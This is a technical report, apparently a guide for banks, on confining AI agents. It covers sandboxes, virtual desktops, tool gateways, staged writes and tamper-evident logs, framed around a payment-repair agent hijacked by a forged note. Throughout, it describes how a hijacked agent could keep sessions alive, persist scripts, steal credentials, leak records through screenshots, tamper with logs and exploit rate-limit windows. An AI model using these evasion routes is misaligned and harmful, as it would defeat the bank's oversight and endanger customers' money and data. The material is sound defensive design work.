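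- **Resource limits.** The script gets one processor core and about a gigabyte of memory.

At the end of the session, the bank deletes the sandbox along with its scratch folder. Anything an attacker installed there disappears too.

The bank also has to decide how much work to put into one session. If the repair agent cleared 1,600 payments a day in a single session, a forged note that arrived at a random point could affect about 800 later payments on average. With a new session for each payment, the note could affect only the payment it came with, provided the tool gateway blocks a hijacked session from filing corrections for any other payment.

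### Sessions on AgentCore

AgentCore creates a microVM when a program sends it a request with a new session number. Later requests with the same number go to the same microVM, which still holds the agent's files and memory. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* says AWS ends the microVM by default after 15 idle minutes or eight hours in total, and then clears its memory. The customer can set both limits to anything from one minute to eight hours, according to AWS's *LifecycleConfiguration*. A payment repair takes very little time, so the bank could set the total limit to a few minutes.

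The idle limit does little against a hostile agent. A background agent reports to AgentCore that it is busy, so a hijacked one could continue to report this and keep running until it reaches the maximum time allowed.

AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* lists several gaps that the customer has to deal with:

- Any code in the microVM can obtain the credentials of the agent's execution role, which is the AWS identity that determines what the agent can do in the bank's cloud account. The agent therefore does hold credentials, and the bank has to keep the role's permissions to a minimum.
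- AgentCore does not check which user a session belongs to. If a bank's wealth-management program sends the wrong session number, one client's question could reach an agent that still has another client's portfolio in memory. The microVM would be working correctly throughout.
- On AgentCore's persistent storage, file permissions have no effect. The bank can mark a file as off limits, but the agent can open it anyway.
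- Callers with the right permission can run commands directly in a session, without going through the model. The bank should give very few people or programs that permission.

### The Kubernetes Agent Sandbox project

Banks that run their own clusters can get a similar service from Agent Sandbox, an open-source project within Kubernetes. Kubernetes (2026) described it in March as still in development, and its documentation has since reached version 1.0.2. Agent Sandbox creates, pauses, resumes and deletes sandboxes. An operator can set a time for automatic deletion, according to Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025). The operator can also keep a pool of running, unused sandboxes, which saves startup time without the risks of reusing a sandbox.

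Agent Sandbox relies on a separate runtime, such as gVisor or Kata, for isolation (Kubernetes, *Agent Sandbox*). The simplest example in the documentation doesn't name a runtime, so a developer who copies it gets the cluster's default, which is usually an ordinary container. A reviewer could easily miss this because the configuration uses the word "sandbox". To prevent this, the bank can adapt an example rule from Kubernetes, which makes the cluster reject any sandbox without a named runtime.

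The project was designed for long-lived agents, which Kubernetes describes as staying mostly idle for weeks and needing to resume exactly where they stopped, with the same host name and files. This suits an assistant that works with one person on one project, but a bank that wants a clean start for every payment has to set up deletion instead.

### Long sessions and reused environments

The longer an environment lasts, the more an attacker can get from one successful injection. An attacker who takes over the repair agent in the morning could change a script that the agent uses all day, collect customer records as they arrive, and wait for a chance to send them out. Genuine payments that arrive later could also go through the altered script.

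Storage that outlives a session can also carry an altered script into the next one. AgentCore can keep a folder when it ends a microVM and attach it to the next, so destroying the microVM does not remove a script stored in that folder. Podala Narasimha warns that a sandbox which serves several users in turn can carry contamination from one to the next, and recommends a new sandbox for each session.

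In August 2026, AWS added an option called Instances for agent work that doesn't fit within the eight-hour limit. InfoQ's *Multi Agent Collaboration Gets Persistent Compute in Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) reports that Instances runs agents on larger virtual machines in the customer's own account. A session on one of these machines can run for 14 days, and several agents can share it.

Kamino (2026), in *AgentCore Runtime Instances have been released!*, tested this with two agents on the same machine. The first wrote a haiku to a shared disk, and the second read and reviewed it. Kamino then stopped and restarted the session. AWS supplied a different machine, but the haiku was still on the disk, as an attacker's file would have been.

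AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* states that agents on the same machine have no security boundary between them, and that any of them can read the credentials of all the others. If the repair agent shared a machine with an agent that reads public news, a malicious web page could give an attacker the repair agent's permissions. In a test by Kamino, one agent could not open a network connection to the other, but a bank shouldn't rely on this partial separation, because AWS does not promise it and agents can bypass it through the shared disk.

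Customers can also give an agent on Instances full administrator powers. AWS then keeps other agents off that machine, but the agent can stop the software that collects its logs, so investigators might have a record that ends early. AWS can still shut the machine down from outside.

### A reference architecture for Kubernetes

The gateway design by Podala Narasimha, an independent researcher, is part of a larger reference architecture for agents on Kubernetes, published in October 2026. The architecture has seven technical layers and assumes a hostile agent:

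| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 1. Identity | Gives each agent its own identity, with short-lived credentials |
| 2. Authorisation and admission | Makes the cluster refuse forbidden changes, even if a request gets around the gateway |
| 3. Execution isolation | Runs generated code under gVisor or Kata |
| 4. Network | Blocks all traffic except to approved destinations |
| 5. Tool mediation | Checks each tool request and its details at a gateway |
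| 6. Data and secrets | Keeps passwords in the tool servers and separates the agent that reads untrusted text from the one that plans actions |
| 7. Detection and response | Watches for suspicious system calls and provides a kill switch |

Human approval and spending limits apply across all seven. The agents, the gateway, the tool servers and the sandboxes for generated code each have a separate area of the cluster with its own rules.

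In one of the paper's worked examples, an attacker tricks an agent into writing a malicious script. The script looks for an access token, but the sandbox has none, and a monitor called Tetragon kills any process that tries to open the token's usual location. If the script then attacks the kernel, it reaches gVisor's kernel or Kata's guest kernel before the host's. It also has no network connection for downloading more tools or sending out what it finds.

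Tetragon monitors system calls in the kernel it runs on. Under Kata, the script's system calls go to the guest kernel, so a copy of Tetragon on the host would probably miss the attempt to open the token. The bank would need a monitor inside the virtual machine, where an attacker could try to disable it.

Tests would settle questions like this, but the paper has no measurements of attacks, delay or cost, and its table of which layers stop which threats is the author's own assessment. For now, the paper is a good checklist but not evidence that the combination works. It proposes useful experiments, such as switching off the upper layers to check whether a lower one stops an attack by itself. The design is for agents that operate computer systems, so a bank would have to write its own rules for payments.

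### Airlock

In most agent products, the software that checks the agent's actions runs on the same machine as the agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* examined four popular agents and found that all of them controlled file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes untrusted input. An attacker who takes over that code can then attack the checks. Even when a microVM separates the two, an escape to the host could let the attacker reach the checks and the logs.

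In November 2026, Abdollahi and colleagues, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, proposed Airlock to deal with this. The design uses two confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects from the host's operating system and virtual machine monitor. The workload machine runs the agent, while the Airlock machine holds the rules and the real passwords and writes the logs. Because the hardware separates both machines from the host, an agent that takes over the host still can't change the rules.

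The workload machine has only two ways to exchange data with anything outside, a socket device for network traffic and a file-system device, and the Airlock machine runs both. If the repair agent ran under Airlock, a request to the tool gateway would go as follows:

1. The agent tries to open a connection, using a fake password that Airlock supplied.
2. A small program in the workload machine catches the attempt and forwards it to the Airlock machine through memory that only the two machines share.
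3. The Airlock machine checks the destination and the type of request against the bank's rules.
4. It records the new connection in a log outside the machine and waits for confirmation.
5. It opens the connection from its own network card, replaces the fake password with the real one and passes the data back and forth.

An attacker who controls the workload machine's kernel can disable the program in step 2 but gains little, because the Airlock machine treats everything it receives as untrusted and the workload machine has no other network connection. The processor can also produce signed evidence of the software each machine started with, which the bank can check before it hands over any passwords.

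The log goes to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. If an attacker later takes over the Airlock machine as well, they could alter only the last few seconds of records of file accesses, name lookups and unencrypted web requests. An encrypted web connection can't open until it has been logged, so a ledger outage would presumably stop the agent from opening new ones, which a bank might well prefer to unrecorded connections.

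#### The measurements

Airlock depends on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, but the researchers had no access to a commercial processor with this feature. They measured performance on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a cheap development board, and emulated the feature in software. They expect Airlock to run faster on a processor with the feature but could not test this.

For messages, the baseline was two processes in one virtual machine. For files, it was a virtual machine with direct access to its disk.

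| Test | Baseline | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip for a 64-byte message | 35.3 microseconds | 30.9 microseconds |
| Round trip for a 256-kilobyte message | 171.8 microseconds | 374.5 microseconds |
| Message throughput | – | 51–70% lower |
| Small file writes, each forced to disk | – | 2.5 times the delay, 35% lower throughput |
| Other file access | – | At most 14% more delay |

Small messages were slightly faster with Airlock, and the two designs were about equal at one kilobyte. Large transfers were much slower with Airlock, but even the slowest ran at 4.1 gigabits a second, far more than a payment message needs. When one virtual machine signalled another, the median round trip took 9.9 microseconds with Airlock's method and 38.5 microseconds with an existing method that goes through the host.

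The most relevant test for a bank timed whole tasks. OpenClaw, running on the model GPT-6.1 Sol, carried out 12 tasks six times in each setup. The baseline was OpenShell, Nvidia's software for confining agents, in one virtual machine. The average task took 85.7 seconds in the baseline, 91.4 seconds with Airlock (7% longer) and 95.0 seconds with Airlock and the external log (about 11% longer than the baseline). Each new encrypted connection waited roughly a quarter of a second for its log entry, and a task opened about 15 such connections.

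These averages understate how much Airlock slows the work it affects, because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model, which takes equally long in either setup. Excluding the model and other remote services, the time per task rose by a third, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds. The averages also depend on how many steps the agent happened to take. Disk-heavy tasks finished 4% sooner with Airlock, apparently because the agent took about one fewer step. The researchers did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

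The figures do not compare Airlock with a tool gateway on a separate machine, so they are less useful to a bank that already runs one. Such a bank already keeps its rules and passwords out of the agent's reach, so Airlock would mainly add protection against a compromised host and a reliable record of file access.

#### What Airlock leaves out

Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, flaws in the processor or its firmware, and attempts to stop the system from working. Airlock also doesn't remove every covert channel. An agent that cooperates with a compromised host could still signal to it, for example by timing its actions. Data on disk needs separate protection, because an attacker who controls the storage could replace it with an older version.

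The guarantees also do not cover wrong answers or the misuse of permitted services. If a forged note persuaded the repair agent to propose a new account number, the agent would send the proposal to the tool gateway, an approved destination. Airlock would add the real password and pass the request on. Its log would show when the agent connected to the gateway but not which account number it proposed, because Airlock records only the outline of network activity. The bank would have to find the number in the gateway's own log.

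## Virtual desktops for agents that work through a screen

Bank systems that can only be used through a screen have no application programming interface (API) to let other programs send them requests. At a mainframe terminal, for example, a clerk types codes into fixed fields and reads the answer off the screen. AWS's *Modernize your workflows* cites a 2024 Gartner report in which 75% of organisations ran old applications without modern APIs, and 71% of Fortune 500 companies ran critical processes on mainframes that other programs could not adequately reach. AWS sells a product for this problem, so it had a reason to pick striking figures. But in *Windows 365 for Agents*, a blog post for administrators of Microsoft systems, Marcussen (2026) also reports that every organisation he works with has at least one system that will never get an API.

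A computer-using agent works from screenshots rather than from a script like the ones BNY's bots followed. Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents* (2026) argues that this makes the agent more robust than a bot, which can fail when the screen layout changes.

### From screenshot to click

Suppose the invented bank keeps its customer records in an old terminal program, and the repair agent has to look up the supplier in Newcastle there. On Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents, with the tools that AWS's *WorkSpaces Applications MCP server* describes and made-up coordinates, one click would go like this:

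1. The agent's program requests a screenshot. AWS's server captures the desktop, which is 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high, and returns the picture.
2. The program sends the picture to the model. The model finds the search box and writes out a request to click 410 pixels across and 220 down.
3. The program signs the request with its AWS credentials. If these permit left clicks, the server performs the click on the desktop.
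4. The terminal program puts the cursor in the search box, as it would for a clerk.
5. The agent's program requests another screenshot, and the model checks the cursor before it asks to type the supplier's name.

A screenshot is slightly out of date by the time the model acts on it. If a warning box opens after the screenshot is taken, a click meant for the search box could land on the warning's OK button. The mistake would show up only in the next screenshot.

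According to AWS's *Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents FAQs*, AWS supplies the desktop, and the customer brings the agent and the model. The agent's program therefore runs outside that desktop and still needs its own network segment and sandbox. The model's operator also receives every screenshot, including any visible records unrelated to the agent's task.

### Windows 365 for Agents

Microsoft released Windows 365 for Agents for general use in the week of 1 June 2026, according to *What's new in Windows 365 for Agents* (2026). The service lends agents Cloud PCs, which are virtual desktops that run in Microsoft's data centres. An administrator creates a pool by choosing the number of machines, their region and the image they start from, and then lists the agents that can use the pool.

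According to Microsoft's *Agent session lifecycle*, the agent checks out a free machine and opens an authenticated connection to a small program inside it, which carries out the clicks and typing. When the agent finishes, it checks the machine back in, and Microsoft resets it for the next agent.

Microsoft's sessions have no maximum length, but they end after 30 minutes without a request. Microsoft suggests that an idle agent occasionally request the screen size to keep its machine. A hijacked agent could do the same for days, so the bank would have to end long sessions itself. AgentCore's ordinary microVMs stop after eight hours at most.

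Each agent has its own user account in Entra, Microsoft's identity service, so the bank can tell an agent's actions from a clerk's in its logs. The tokens that prove the agent's identity work only on the machine it checked out, and Microsoft destroys them when the session ends, according to Microsoft's *Security overview*. A person can watch the session live, take over the mouse and keyboard, and hand control back. Microsoft recommends this kind of human involvement for financial transactions and regulated work.

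Many banks keep their mainframes in their own data centres, which agents on Windows 365 could not easily reach at first. In June 2026, Microsoft's *In development* still listed access to on-premises applications as unreleased. Microsoft announced a preview in November, according to Marcussen. A bank would normally wait for the finished version before connecting it to a payments system.

The bank also has to find out whose network the desktop is on. Microsoft's *Windows 365 Azure network connection* recommends a Microsoft-hosted network for Windows 365 in general, unless the desktop needs a direct route to the customer's own systems or an older type of login. The bank's route tables and firewalls don't cover a Microsoft-hosted network, so the bank would have to restrict outgoing traffic on the desktop itself or through a separate filtering service.

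### Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents

AWS opened a preview of Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents in May 2026 and made it generally available on 30 June. *Announcing general availability of Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents* (2026) mentions mainframes as one of the systems that agents can operate. It also mentions trade settlement, the exchange of securities for money after a trade, as one of the tasks. The customer sets up a fleet of machines from an image and attaches a "stack", a group of settings that includes what agents can do on those machines.

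AWS's *Get started providing agents with access to WorkSpaces Applications* lists a separate permission for each type of mouse and keyboard action, and the bank can let an agent see the screen without letting it click or type. However, the tutorial's example grants every action on every stack, so a developer who copies it gives the agent far more access than the repair job needs.

Operators can watch a session in a web browser and press a button to stop the agent, which then has to start a new session before it can continue. AWS also lets them revoke access during a session. Neither control reverses a payment the agent has already released, and an agent can click through a confirmation box before an observer can read it.

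The June release added domain identities, which let the agent log in with an account in Active Directory, the system many companies use to manage staff accounts on Windows. The bank can apply its existing access rules to that account. The release also added direct tool calls, which let the agent use programs on the desktop without clicking. AWS claims these calls are more accurate, faster and cheaper than working through the screen, but gives no figures.

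During the preview, AWS did not support private endpoints for agent access, according to its *Learn more about agents accessing WorkSpaces*. A bank whose agents run in an isolated VPC should check whether that has changed, because without a private endpoint the agents would need a route to the internet just to operate a desktop.

### Documented properties and general claims

Both companies describe some behaviour, such as the 30-minute idle limit, precisely enough for a customer to test. Other statements are too general to test or depend on how the customer sets up the product.

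| Property | What the vendor documents | What the bank still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Clean start | Microsoft resets the machine after every session. AWS can destroy the machine at the end of a session | Whether the reset removes everything. On AWS, the agent's program has to ask for the destruction |
| Separate identity | Both support accounts just for agents | What those accounts can do inside each application |
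| Limits on actions | AWS has a permission for each type of action | Microsoft mentions approved commands and protected processes in *Agent session lifecycle* without listing them |
| Network isolation | Microsoft's machines accept no direct connections from the internet | AWS promises the same isolation that staff have, which is only as good as the bank's staff desktops |
| Threat monitoring | Microsoft's Defender software can run on the machine | Whether anyone has installed it |
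| Records | AWS can log each tool call | The bank has to turn this on |

None of this documentation includes an independent test. A Microsoft consultant quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s new cloud PCs place AI agents under enterprise controls* (2026) went further than the documentation and said that agents can work in this environment "without negatively impacting production systems". That isn't always true, because an agent that logs in to a production system can damage it from any desktop.

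Smaller vendors make similar promises. Replica Cyber (2026) announced isolated environments for banks' agents, which it says eliminate "any direct path to the corporate network", but the announcement doesn't explain how. Buyers can reasonably ask for the network rules and a test. During Microsoft's preview, *Windows 365 for Agents (W365A) Reference*, judeper's governance guide for financial firms, advised against treating the product as a baseline control until Microsoft had published full operating guidance and the firm had formally accepted the risk.

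### Hardening the desktop

Hardening an agent's desktop means removing whatever the task doesn't need. An ordinary staff desktop has a web browser, email, office software and a command prompt, all of which would help an attacker who controls the agent. Microsoft was still developing a recommended set of security settings for agents' desktops in June 2026, so early customers had to choose their own.

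An application allowlist stops Windows from starting any program the bank hasn't approved. For the repair agent, the list could contain the terminal program and the parts of Windows it depends on. The bank should leave out command prompts and anything that runs macros, because AWS's typing tool accepts 10,000 characters at a time, enough for working malware. Microsoft's interface also has an action that runs commands, according to Microsoft's *Architecture overview*, and the bank should check that the allowlist covers it.

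Virtual desktops often let people copy text and files to and from their own computers. The bank should block this for the agent and for anyone who watches it. Data can still leave through the agent's screenshots. An agent that captures a new screen of 20 customer records every five seconds can collect 14,400 records in an hour without copying a file. A daily cap on the number of records the account can open would limit this more directly than blocking copying.

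The bank must also block general web browsing, to limit prompt injection and leaks. If the old application runs in a browser, the bank can restrict the browser to that application's address. Network rules outside the desktop should enforce the same limit by letting the desktop connect only to the application.

Microsoft has also released Execution Containers for Windows 11, which control the files and networks an agent can reach, according to JC's *Microsoft transforma o Windows em plataforma para inteligência híbrida* (2026). They suit agents whose program runs on the Windows machine, but would probably add little for an agent that sends clicks from elsewhere, because those clicks act on ordinary applications outside the container.

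Session recordings let investigators review what an agent did. AWS can save screenshots to a storage bucket, but these appear to be only the ones the agent requests, so the record could have gaps if the agent types without requesting any. In the preview, AWS also uploaded them with the agent's own credentials. An agent with permission to write to the bucket might be able to replace an incriminating screenshot with a harmless one, unless the bank sets the bucket to keep old versions. A continuous recording that the agent's account cannot change or delete would be better evidence.

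Finally, resetting a desktop removes a malicious program only if the program isn't also in the image used for the reset. According to AWS's *Overview*, an agent can connect to an image builder, the machine on which a customer prepares the image for later desktops. This could save an administrator some work, but a hijacked agent could plant a program there that every new desktop would then contain. The repair agent should have no access to the image builder.

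### What the account can do

Even on a desktop with perfect network isolation, an agent can do everything its account allows in the application. Suppose the bank's old payments program has two roles, clerk and supervisor, and clerks can both correct payments and release them. To correct a country code, the repair agent needs a clerk's account, which also lets it release payments. Network rules can't block releases while allowing corrections, because both actions use the same connection.

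With single sign-on, an agent connected to a Cloud PC can open company applications and data without logging in again, according to Microsoft's *Agent authentication model*. The repair agent could therefore open any application that accepts its Entra account, even if the job doesn't require it, unless the allowlist or the bank's access rules prevent it.

Companies can restrict agents' identities more than people's, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft is giving agents their own Cloud PC capabilities*. But a program from the 1990s may keep its own list of users and roles, which Entra and Active Directory do not control. The bank then has to add a narrower role inside the old program, and it may have few people left who know how. If it can't, it could give the agent a read-only account or require a second account, held by a person, for every release.

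### What survives between tasks

Pooled machines save money because agents share them, but one agent may use a machine on which another has just handled customer records. Keeping those records from the next agent depends on resetting the machine between sessions. The bank can test the reset with a pool of one machine. It leaves marked files in several folders, a saved login and some text on the clipboard during one session, then looks for them in the next.

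On AWS, the desktop keeps running by default after the agent disconnects, until it reaches a timeout that the bank sets for the fleet. The agent's program can send AWS a request to destroy the machine immediately, but a short timeout is safer because a hijacked program could skip that request.

Some data is deliberately kept after a session ends. AWS offers home folders and saved application settings that carry over from one session to the next. Microsoft advises developers to save an agent's progress outside the machine, since everything on the machine is lost if the session is interrupted. Saving progress makes sense for work that takes days. For a payment repair that takes a few minutes, the bank can save nothing and start again if the session is interrupted.

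The reset also doesn't clear data stored in the old application. If two agents share a mainframe account, one could alter a saved payment template that the other later uses, even though each started on a clean desktop. Giving each agent a separate account reduces this risk, but the bank still has to check which templates and drafts the accounts can share.

### Passwords typed into the session

Mainframes may ask for their own user name and password. Microsoft's blog post suggests that a person can take control of the session to "provide credentials" and then return it to the agent. This would be a bad habit in a bank because the agent stays connected during the takeover. A hijacked agent might be able to take screenshots while the clerk types, and a program it started earlier could record the keystrokes even if the screen shows only asterisks.

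Even if the password stays secret, the agent then works under the clerk's login. Microsoft's *Identity and security* states that agents "never reuse or impersonate user credentials", but this can't be true once someone has logged in for the agent. The agent's separate identity in Entra would still be correct, but the mainframe's own log would attribute the agent's actions to the clerk.

The bank should create a mainframe account for the agent and have a sign-in program enter the password before the agent gets control. The password is still briefly on the machine, so it should give access to nothing else and be changed often. AWS's watch-and-stop mode avoids the handover problem because the observer cannot type into the session.

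### Checking a click

The repair agent could correct the same payment through the tool gateway or through the desktop. A gateway request specifies the country field and its new value, so the gateway can check the change. On the desktop, the agent clicks a point on the screen and then types two letters. That click could select the country field or release the payment, depending on what was on the screen at that moment. AWS can forbid right-clicks or dragging, but permission to left-click covers every button in the application.

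The bank could have a second model examine the latest screenshot before each click. This would probably catch some errors, but the second model would read the same forged note as the first and might be misled by it too. A more dependable check compares the payment record before and after the session and holds the payment if anything except the address has changed. This only works if the payment can't leave the bank before the comparison is done.

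With AWS's direct tool calls, the bank could write a small tool that only changes a payment's country code, install it on the desktop image, and let the agent see the screen but not click or type. The agent would then have no way to press the release button. The tool has to return within five seconds. One AWS permission covers all the forwarded tools on a stack, so the bank should install only the tools this agent needs. If the old program has no API, the tool itself has to work through the screen by script, and the bank would again be maintaining a scripted bot, though a much smaller one that handles a single field.

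Using the desktop only for reading is safer still for the repair agent. The agent looks up the supplier in the old customer program with an account that can't change anything, and files its correction through the tool gateway. If an attacker took over the agent with a forged note, they could see whatever customer records that account can open, but the screen would have no button that moves money.

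## The controlled connection to core banking and trading systems

Even a flawless sandbox would still let the repair agent file a false correction, because the agent's job is to file corrections. The harm an attacker could do this way depends on the tool gateway and the systems behind it.

Until now, a clerk at the invented bank has reviewed every proposal. Suppose the bank lets corrections to payments of up to €5,000 take effect without review. The agent would still only file proposals, but some of them would move money automatically.

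### One request through the gateway

The agent has settled on England for the supplier in Newcastle and asks the gateway to set the country code of payment 4471 to GB. The bank's payments software started this session on behalf of a particular clerk and gave it a token, a signed piece of data that names the agent, the clerk and the payment and expires after five minutes. The gateway handles the request in seven steps:

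1. **Identity.** It checks the token's signature and expiry time, which establishes which agent sent the request.
2. **Delegated authority.** It looks up what the clerk can do and what the agent can do, and allows only actions that appear on both lists. If the clerk can't correct foreign payments, an agent working for that clerk can't either.
3. **Arguments.** It confirms that the payment number matches the token, that the request changes only the country field, and that GB is a real country code.
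4. **Limits.** It finds the payment's amount in the bank's own records, since a hostile agent could understate it, and counts the agent's recent corrections.
5. **Credential.** It takes the password for the correction queue from a password store and adds it to the request.
6. **Execution.** It files the correction and returns a short confirmation to the agent.
7. **Record.** It logs the request, the checks and the outcome. The first entry goes in before step 6, so that a crash can't leave a correction with no record.

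Because the token names one payment, a forged note in payment 4471 can't lead to a correction of payment 4472.

Step 2 gets harder when agents pass work to other agents. *AgentCap* (2026) proposes a gateway that accepts a helper agent's request only after tracing the request's chain of tokens back to one issued under the policy. Each link in the chain should be able to remove permissions but not add them.

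### Checking the values as well as the tool

Many agents run without step 3. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three control which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the agent is allowed to use the particular values in a request, so an attacker's account number goes through like any other. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because an attacker tricks it into using its own authority on the attacker's behalf.

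In a test with a simulated payments system, LangChain's ordinary code changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. Mellafe Zuvic's gate, ScopeGate, blocked the same request because the account was not on the operator's approved list. ScopeGate also blocked 48 hand-written attacks. An attacking model then had 40 tries and was told the reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorised requests, and ScopeGate blocked them all. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate requests. The tests were small, and Mellafe Zuvic both built the gate and designed the attacks.

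The tests found one bug in an early version of ScopeGate, which accepted "NaN" as an amount. NaN is a special value meaning "not a number", and any check of whether it is greater than a number comes out false. A gate that refuses amounts greater than €5,000 therefore lets it pass. ScopeGate now accepts only a finite number between zero and the ceiling.

A list of approved accounts works for a merchant with one payout account, but the repair agent deals with thousands of beneficiaries. *ToolFence* (2026) instead requires the recipient and amount to come from the user's own request, and permits the payment once. That would suit an assistant asked to pay a named person €200. The repair agent is told only to clear the next item, with no recipient or amount given, so *AgentCap*'s approach fits better. The bank marks certain data fields as trusted, and a sensitive value such as a recipient must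 appear in one of them, so an account number that appears only in the payer's note fails the check.

This check establishes where a value came from, but not whether it is the right one. The customer's record is a trusted source and lists the supplier in each Newcastle, so the gateway would accept either supplier.

Narrow tools make all of this easier, because a gateway can check a payment number and a two-letter code with far less room for error than a command. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes how IBM's security researchers attacked two commercial agent products in 2025. One product let its agent run terminal commands from an approved list, but some of those commands could start other programs, so the testers could run whatever they liked.

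The same product described its failed attempts in comments that attackers could read, which helped them improve the next attempt. A gateway should therefore tell the agent only that it refused the request, and keep the reason in its log. Refusals are also a useful warning. Under *AgentCap*, each refusal lowers the agent's trust score. The invented bank could simply end a session after three refusals.

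The protocol that connects the agent to its tools also needs checking. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard published by the AI company Anthropic. American Banker's *Unpatched AI flaw poses risk to banking sector* reports that researchers at OX Security ran their own commands on six live platforms by abusing the way MCP starts tools on the local machine. According to OX, Anthropic considers this behaviour expected and leaves it to developers to keep unsafe input out. A bank can avoid the problem by running its tools on other machines and keeping the list of tools in a file the agent can't edit.

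### Keeping passwords away from the agent

If the agent had the password for the correction queue, one mistaken network rule would let it file corrections there directly and skip every check. It could also send the password to an attacker, who could keep using it after the bank destroyed the sandbox. Adding the password at the gateway removes both risks.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* tested four agents, and an attack that collects stored credentials worked only on OpenClaw. In one of IBM's tests, Eykholt and colleagues found certificates and the addresses of internal services inside the agent's container. These are less obvious targets, but they could have helped an intruder reach other systems.

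The agent does still hold its token. A thief could use that to correct one payment, through the gateway, within five minutes.

All these passwords make the gateway a much more attractive target than the agent. If the gateway used a single administrator account, one flaw could expose every system behind it. The bank should give each tool its own account with only the permissions that tool needs. The filing tool's account, for example, needs to add entries to the correction queue but not to read or delete them.

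### Reading from a copy and staging the writes

The agent's lookup tool can use a read-only copy of the customer database instead of the live one. The copy receives changes from the live database and never sends any back, so an attacker who found a flaw in the lookup tool could not alter a real customer's record through it.

The copy may run seconds or minutes behind the original, so the agent could read an old address just after the customer has changed it. The copy also holds the same confidential data as the original, so the bank should limit the tool to the customer whose payment is in the token and to the fields that a repair requires, such as suppliers' names, addresses and account numbers.

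For changes, the bank can use staged writes. The agent's proposal waits in the correction queue, and a separate program, the commit service, decides whether to carry it out. This service contains no language model, and it is the only part of the process that can write to the payments system. For each proposal, it does the following:

1. It reads the live payment and compares its version number with the one that the agent saw. If anyone has changed the payment since, it rejects the proposal.
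2. It repeats the gateway's checks on the fields and the amount, in case the gateway has a bug.
3. It sends corrections to payments above €5,000 to a clerk.
4. It writes the remaining corrections to the payments system and releases those payments.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites research in which buffering an agent's external actions for validation reduced irreversible mistakes. The bank can also hold each correction for a few minutes before releasing the payment, so staff have time to cancel it.

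### The same request twice

If the gateway files a correction but its reply gets lost, the agent treats the request as failed and tries again. Repeating a request to release a payment sends the money twice, although repeating one that sets a country code to GB does no harm.

The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique label for one intended action. The commit service stores the key along with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result and does nothing else. The service has to save the key and the release in a single database transaction. Otherwise, a crash between the two could leave a released payment with no key, and the next attempt would release the payment again.

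The agent must not choose the key, since a hostile agent could invent a new one for every attempt. The gateway can instead build the key from the payment number and the type of action. ScopeGate refuses certain requests that have no key, but it checks only that a key exists, so the system behind it must still detect repeated requests.

Agents can also reuse an approval. Shah and Kathrotia describe agents that retry a step or resume after a crash and obtain a new single-use token each time. Each token is valid once, as intended, but one human approval authorises several executions. To prevent this, the service that issues the tokens has to keep a permanent count of how often it has used each approval.

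That count has to persist when the agent is reset. Restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't reverse a payment it has already caused, and if the reset also erased the record of that payment, the agent might well start it again.

### Logs the agent can't change

Log tampering worked on three of the four agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. The gateway and the commit service should therefore write the log entries and send them to a store that the agent can't reach.

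A hash chain makes later changes to log records visible. A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint, which is almost certainly different for different data. For each new record *rᵢ*, the log computes *hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁*, *rᵢ*), where *H* is the hash function and *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous fingerprint. Changing an old record therefore changes its fingerprint and every one after it. But an attacker who controls the whole store can recompute the chain, or cut off the last few records, leaving a shorter but valid chain. The bank can catch both by regularly copying the latest fingerprint to a system with different administrators.

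Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, built a logger of this kind. It added a median of 22 microseconds and 711 bytes per record for an agent's actions. If the repair agent makes three tool requests for each of 1,600 daily repairs, the records take up about 3.4 megabytes a day, so neither time nor storage is a reason to leave anything out of the log.

A log that records only an agent's tool requests can miss most faults. The researchers planted faults in 120 runs, including approvals that the agent reused after a reset. A log of tool requests alone was enough to detect 17% of the faults, compared with 98% for a log that also recorded what entered the agent's memory, what authority each action had and what a reset restored. The researchers designed both the faults and the log, so a real bank should expect to detect less than 98%, but logging only tool requests is probably a real weakness.

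For the repair agent, the log must include the old and new values of each field, the sources the agent read and any approval. These details are confidential too. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing keyed hashes of identifiers in the main log and the full text in a restricted store. They acknowledge that, under their design, an agent may still find a channel that nobody logs or flood the log with useless events.

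IBM's testers found that existing monitoring missed their activity because it came from trusted internal services rather than outside addresses. Alerts for the repair agent should therefore depend on whether its actions fit its job. Looking up a customer with no rejected payment, for example, would trigger an alert regardless of the address the request came from.

### How much money the bank could lose

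With limits in place, the bank can calculate the most that misused payments could cost it before it stops the agent:

Maximum loss = the smaller of *v* × *r* × *t* and *C*

Here *v* is the highest value of one action, *r* is the number of actions allowed per hour, *t* is the number of hours until the bank detects the problem and stops the agent, and *C* is a cap on the total. If the repair agent can trigger automatic corrections on 20 payments an hour, each worth up to €5,000, and the bank needs half an hour to stop it, the maximum is 5,000 × 20 × 0.5 = €50,000. A total cap of €30,000 would lower the maximum to €30,000.

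The formula holds only if the commit service spaces the corrections evenly, one every three minutes. A counter that allows 20 in any hour would let a hostile agent make all 20 in the first minute, which doubles the loss to €100,000. If the counter resets on the hour, the agent could make 20 corrections just before eleven o'clock and 20 just after, for a loss of €200,000. The limit also has to cover all the agent's sessions together, because ten sessions with separate counters could cause ten times the loss.

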